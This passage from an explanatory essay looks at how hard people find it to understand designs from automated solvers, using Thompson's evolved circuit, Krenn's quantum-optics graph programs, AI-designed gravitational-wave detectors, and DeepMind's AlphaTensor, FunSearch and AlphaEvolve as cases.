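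Later measurements showed that about 20 billionths of a second after the input goes high, all the circuit's logic settles into a fixed state and stays there until the input drops. Investigators monitored internal signals and power consumption during this time and found no activity. Yet the circuit somehow registers how long the pulse lasted, because its output is correct for that length within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops.

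The investigators made progress by studying the circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. One part of the final circuit oscillates in a similar way, and the rest turns those oscillations into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the paths between these parts, where they apparently adjust the timing. The investigators never established how the first part registers the pulse's length. They guessed that a stray charge slowly builds up or drains away, but neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect.

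Their partial explanation was still useful because it showed that the logic resets in every cycle of the input, so the circuit is unlikely to fail suddenly after hours of normal operation. But without the missing reason, nobody could predict from the design how well the circuit would work elsewhere. When Thompson moved it to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Thompson's solver was a trial-and-error search that used no knowledge of electronics, so explaining its circuit took far more ability than the solver had. Engineers normally make circuits understandable by giving each part a separate job and using a clock, so that signals settle before another part reads them. Thompson deliberately left out these restrictions. His circuit was much smaller than a conventional one would have been, but a full explanation would have to include the physics of one particular piece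 of silicon.

### Photon experiments drawn as graphs

The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues use computers to design experiments with light. A typical goal is to put several photons into an entangled state, in which they share a single quantum state even when they are far apart. Their early program MELVIN tried sequences of optical parts. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that these sequences were badly organised and that scientists needed weeks or even months to work out the principles behind them. Krenn told Scientific American that his team could generalise one solution as soon as they understood it.

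MELVIN's successor, Theseus, describes an experiment as a graph. Each point is a path that a photon can take to a detector, and each line is a source that may send a pair of photons down two of the paths. A line's colour gives a property of its photons, such as their polarisation, and its weight gives the strength of the source. Physicists often keep only the runs in which every detector receives one photon. The terms of the resulting state then correspond to the sets of lines that touch every point exactly once.

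For example, suppose blue lines join *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, while red lines join *a* to *c* and *b* to *d*. The two blue lines touch every point once, and so do the two red lines. Any pair of one blue and one red line meets at one point and misses another, so the four photons must be all blue or all red, which is a well-known entangled state. A reader can see this from the drawing without knowing any quantum mechanics.

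Theseus starts with every possible line and adjusts their weights until the graph produces nearly the right state. It then removes lines one at a time, readjusting the rest, as long as the result stays good. For a state of six photons with three colours, it starts with 135 lines. Physicists had proved that this method cannot produce that state perfectly, because at least one unwanted combination of lines always appears.

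Theseus found a way to make the unwanted combination as rare as one likes. Each wanted combination contains one weakened line, of weight ω, while the unwanted one contains three, so their amplitudes are ω and ω³. If ω is 0.3, the unwanted combination accounts for less than 0.3% of the results, but the experiment succeeds only about a tenth as often as at full strength. Krenn and colleagues could see from the graph that the same method works with more photons and more colours, without running the program again.

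The group had wanted this kind of understanding. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, explain that the group had struggled to say what it would mean to understand a design until they read the philosopher Henk de Regt. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without calculating them exactly. The group chose graphs partly to make that possible.

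Theseus was also much faster. It took about a second to find a type of quantum gate that had once taken 150,000 processor-hours, which left time for removing lines from the graphs. So the use of graphs probably explains only part of why the results were so readable. The reports of quick understanding also come from the people who invented the method, and nobody seems to have timed other physicists.

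Even the inventors could find a graph baffling. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) introduced a later program, which Krenn's student Sören Arlt used to look for a way of entangling two particles that had never interacted. The program's design looked nothing like the experiment Anton Zeilinger had proposed for this in 1993, and Krenn was "convinced that it must be wrong", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The design used an idea from another area of optics. The group needed a separate mathematical analysis to confirm the design, and in December 2024 a Chinese team reported that it worked in the laboratory.

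### One program for a whole family of experiments

A single design does not show which of its features are essential. A program that has to produce designs for four, six and eight photons is more likely to contain what those designs have in common. *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (Arlt, Duan and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026) uses this idea. A language model receives the first three states in a family and writes a short Python program that should produce an experiment for any member of the family.

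Arlt and colleagues made the training data by working in the easy direction, from program to states. A computer wrote random programs, ran each one for three sizes, and calculated the states that the resulting experiments would produce. The team generated 56 million such examples and trained a fairly small model to go the other way, from the states to the program.

They then tried twenty families of states that interest physicists. For six of them, the model found a program that kept working beyond the three states it was given. Physicists already knew a general rule for four of these six, but the other two were new. One of the new rules is for rows of particles in which no two neighbours both point up. The first three states in this family have 5, 8 and 13 terms. The program contains a loop that adds the same building block each time the row grows, and a physicist would learn the rule from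 that loop.

For another six families, the programs reproduced the first three states but got later ones wrong. In one of these families, the larger states lacked some terms, and the designs contained crystals that did nothing. Three examples never determine a rule, so a reader could understand such a program perfectly and still learn the wrong pattern. Only simulating larger cases reveals the mistake, and Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, notes that the model does not run these simulations itself. As of April 2026, nobody had built the new experiments.

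In the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026), Krenn says that earlier machine designs often took his group days or weeks to understand, "if we understood them at all". The study tested whether the new programs generate the right states. It did not measure how well physicists understand the programs, though they are surely easier to read than a list of optical parts.

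### Detectors simplified until people could explain them

Gravitational-wave detectors are a harder case because they are much larger. In LIGO, the American observatory that first detected these waves, laser light bounces along two four-kilometre arms, and a passing wave slightly changes their lengths. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better layouts with a program that adjusted up to 463 settings on a grid of mirrors, beam splitters and lasers. Making a mirror completely transparent effectively removes it, so the grid can represent LIGO's layout and a vast number of others.

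They compared the results with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, after retuning Voyager for each range of frequencies:

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Better designs | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

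These add up to 59 designs, although the paper also gives the number as 50. A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect sources twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume. The best design for neutron-star mergers is 4.1 times as sensitive on average, which could mean almost 69 times as many observations. But all these gains come from simulations that leave out some sources of noise. The researchers found unacceptably high heat noise in their simplified designs with very short cavities and had to rework them. *Physical Review X* published the study in April 2025. According to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a few of the designs could become upgrades to existing detectors if tests succeed.

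The paper explains only three of the designs in detail. Rana Adhikari, one of its authors, told Quanta Magazine that the program's first outputs were "just a mess". The team made them readable by removing every part that had little effect on sensitivity, then manually replacing complicated arrangements with simpler ones that did the same job. The team still needed months to understand what the program had done. One design sends the light through an extra three-kilometre loop before measuring it. The physicists eventually connected this to a theoretical idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. As with the Jacobian counterexample, the explanation used an idea that specialists already had.

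The simulator helped the physicists understand the supernova design, which contains two ten-gram mirrors. They reran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot push. The signal became about a thousand times weaker, so the light's push on the mirrors must amplify the signal. This is the same kind of test as removing a piece from a chessboard and rerunning the engine.

Simplifying a design can also change what the explanation is about. Krenn and colleagues accepted half the original sensitivity to get a clear version of the neutron-star design. They explain why the simple version works, but not how the original achieves the rest of its sensitivity. Someone who wants the full sensitivity would have to build parts that nobody has explained.

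Searches for designs are also getting faster. *neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) trains a neural network to stand in for the slow simulators that such searches rely on. If each design still takes months to understand, faster searches will leave a growing share of designs unexplained. In a May 2026 talk, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn argue that new tools for interpreting designs will be essential.

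### Tables of numbers and readable programs

DeepMind has built systems that discover algorithms in two forms. AlphaTensor, from 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, with fewer multiplications. For two-by-two matrices, the school method needs eight, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven. One of his seven products is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), and he adds it to the first and last entries of the answer. AlphaTensor represents each product as three lists, which show the entries it uses from the first matrix, those it uses from the second, and the entries of the answer it contributes to. For Strassen's product above, all three lists are 1, 0, 0, 1.

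In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 products, while using Strassen's method twice takes 49. Each product needs three lists of sixteen numbers, so the whole answer is a table of 2,256 zeros and ones. Anyone can check it by multiplying everything out, but the table doesn't show which products belong together or why 47 are enough.

People could still build on such a table without understanding it. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced AlphaTensor's method for five-by-five matrices from 96 products to 95. They had a computer rearrange the method in ways that kept it correct until one product was no longer needed.

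FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, returns short programs. A language model writes many versions of a program, another program runs and scores them, and the best ones go back to the model as examples to improve. One task was to find large *cap sets*, which are sets of points, each with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Mathematicians can build very large cap sets from smaller collections of points that satisfy certain rules, and FunSearch wrote a program that produced a new collection of this kind, in which each point has twelve coordinates.

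When the researchers read that program, they noticed a symmetry they had not specified. The twelve coordinates fell into four groups of three, and rotating the coordinates within any group left the collection unchanged. They then told FunSearch to look only for collections with this kind of symmetry. With 24 coordinates there are about 282 billion possible points, but only about 214 million if points that differ only by such rotations are counted as one. The smaller search found collections that could not be found before, which raised the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2202 per dimension.

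Here the researchers improved on the solver's result after reading its program, and they needed only to spot a symmetry in a few lines of code. AlphaTensor's tables may well contain similar patterns, but a reader would have to find them among thousands of numbers. The symmetry is not a full explanation, because it helped the researchers decide where to search but doesn't explain why good collections have it.

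AlphaEvolve, from 2025, extends the approach to longer programs. One of its results is a rule that Google uses to decide which machine in a data centre should run a job. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule picks the machine with the lowest value of

*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores 3, while one with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores 5.8, so the job goes to the first. The sum of the last two terms is lowest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favors machines where the job would use the same fraction of the free processors and the free memory. Otherwise a machine can run out of processors while much of its memory is still free, and no other job can use that memory. An engineer could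 work this out in a few minutes, but could not tell from the formula why all four terms have equal weight.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply four-by-four complex matrices with 48 products. Here the program it wrote was a search procedure, which produced another table. Reading the program shows how the table was found, but someone who wants to know why 48 products are enough is no better off than with AlphaTensor.

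### What a better language can replace

In all these cases, people chose the form of the answer before the solver started, and that choice determined much of the work needed to explain it. Thompson let his circuit use any physical effect in the chip, so the people explaining it had to consider all of them. Theseus could return only a graph, which leaves out everything about an experiment that does not affect the photons' state. A physicist reading one does not have to work out which details to ignore.

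A good language therefore lets the explainer be less capable, but developing that language takes ability in the first place. Krenn and several colleagues spent years working out how graphs correspond to optical experiments, though they only had to do this once, and every design since then has benefited. The solver can also remain human-blind, because it needs no information about its readers. Training a solver to be readable, by contrast, requires a reader, or a stand-in for one, to judge its answers.

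The choice of language can also exclude good answers. If Thompson had insisted on ordinary digital logic, he would have ruled out the tiny circuit that evolution found. The detector grid could express a huge range of layouts, which is partly why its raw outputs were unreadable. Removing parts afterwards is a compromise that lets the solver search freely, but the simplification may reduce performance.

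A readable language is also not enough if the answer is long. Mathematicians can read Lean, but the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof were still not easy to understand. FunSearch's programs were easy to learn from partly because they were short.

Even a very short program can leave out the reason it works. Arlt and colleagues illustrate their method with a program that draws a regular polygon with N sides by repeating two commands N times, first drawing a line and then turning left by 360/N degrees. Anyone can use it to draw a seven-sided figure without knowing why 360 is divided by N. The reason is that the pen has to turn through one full circle to end up facing the way it started.
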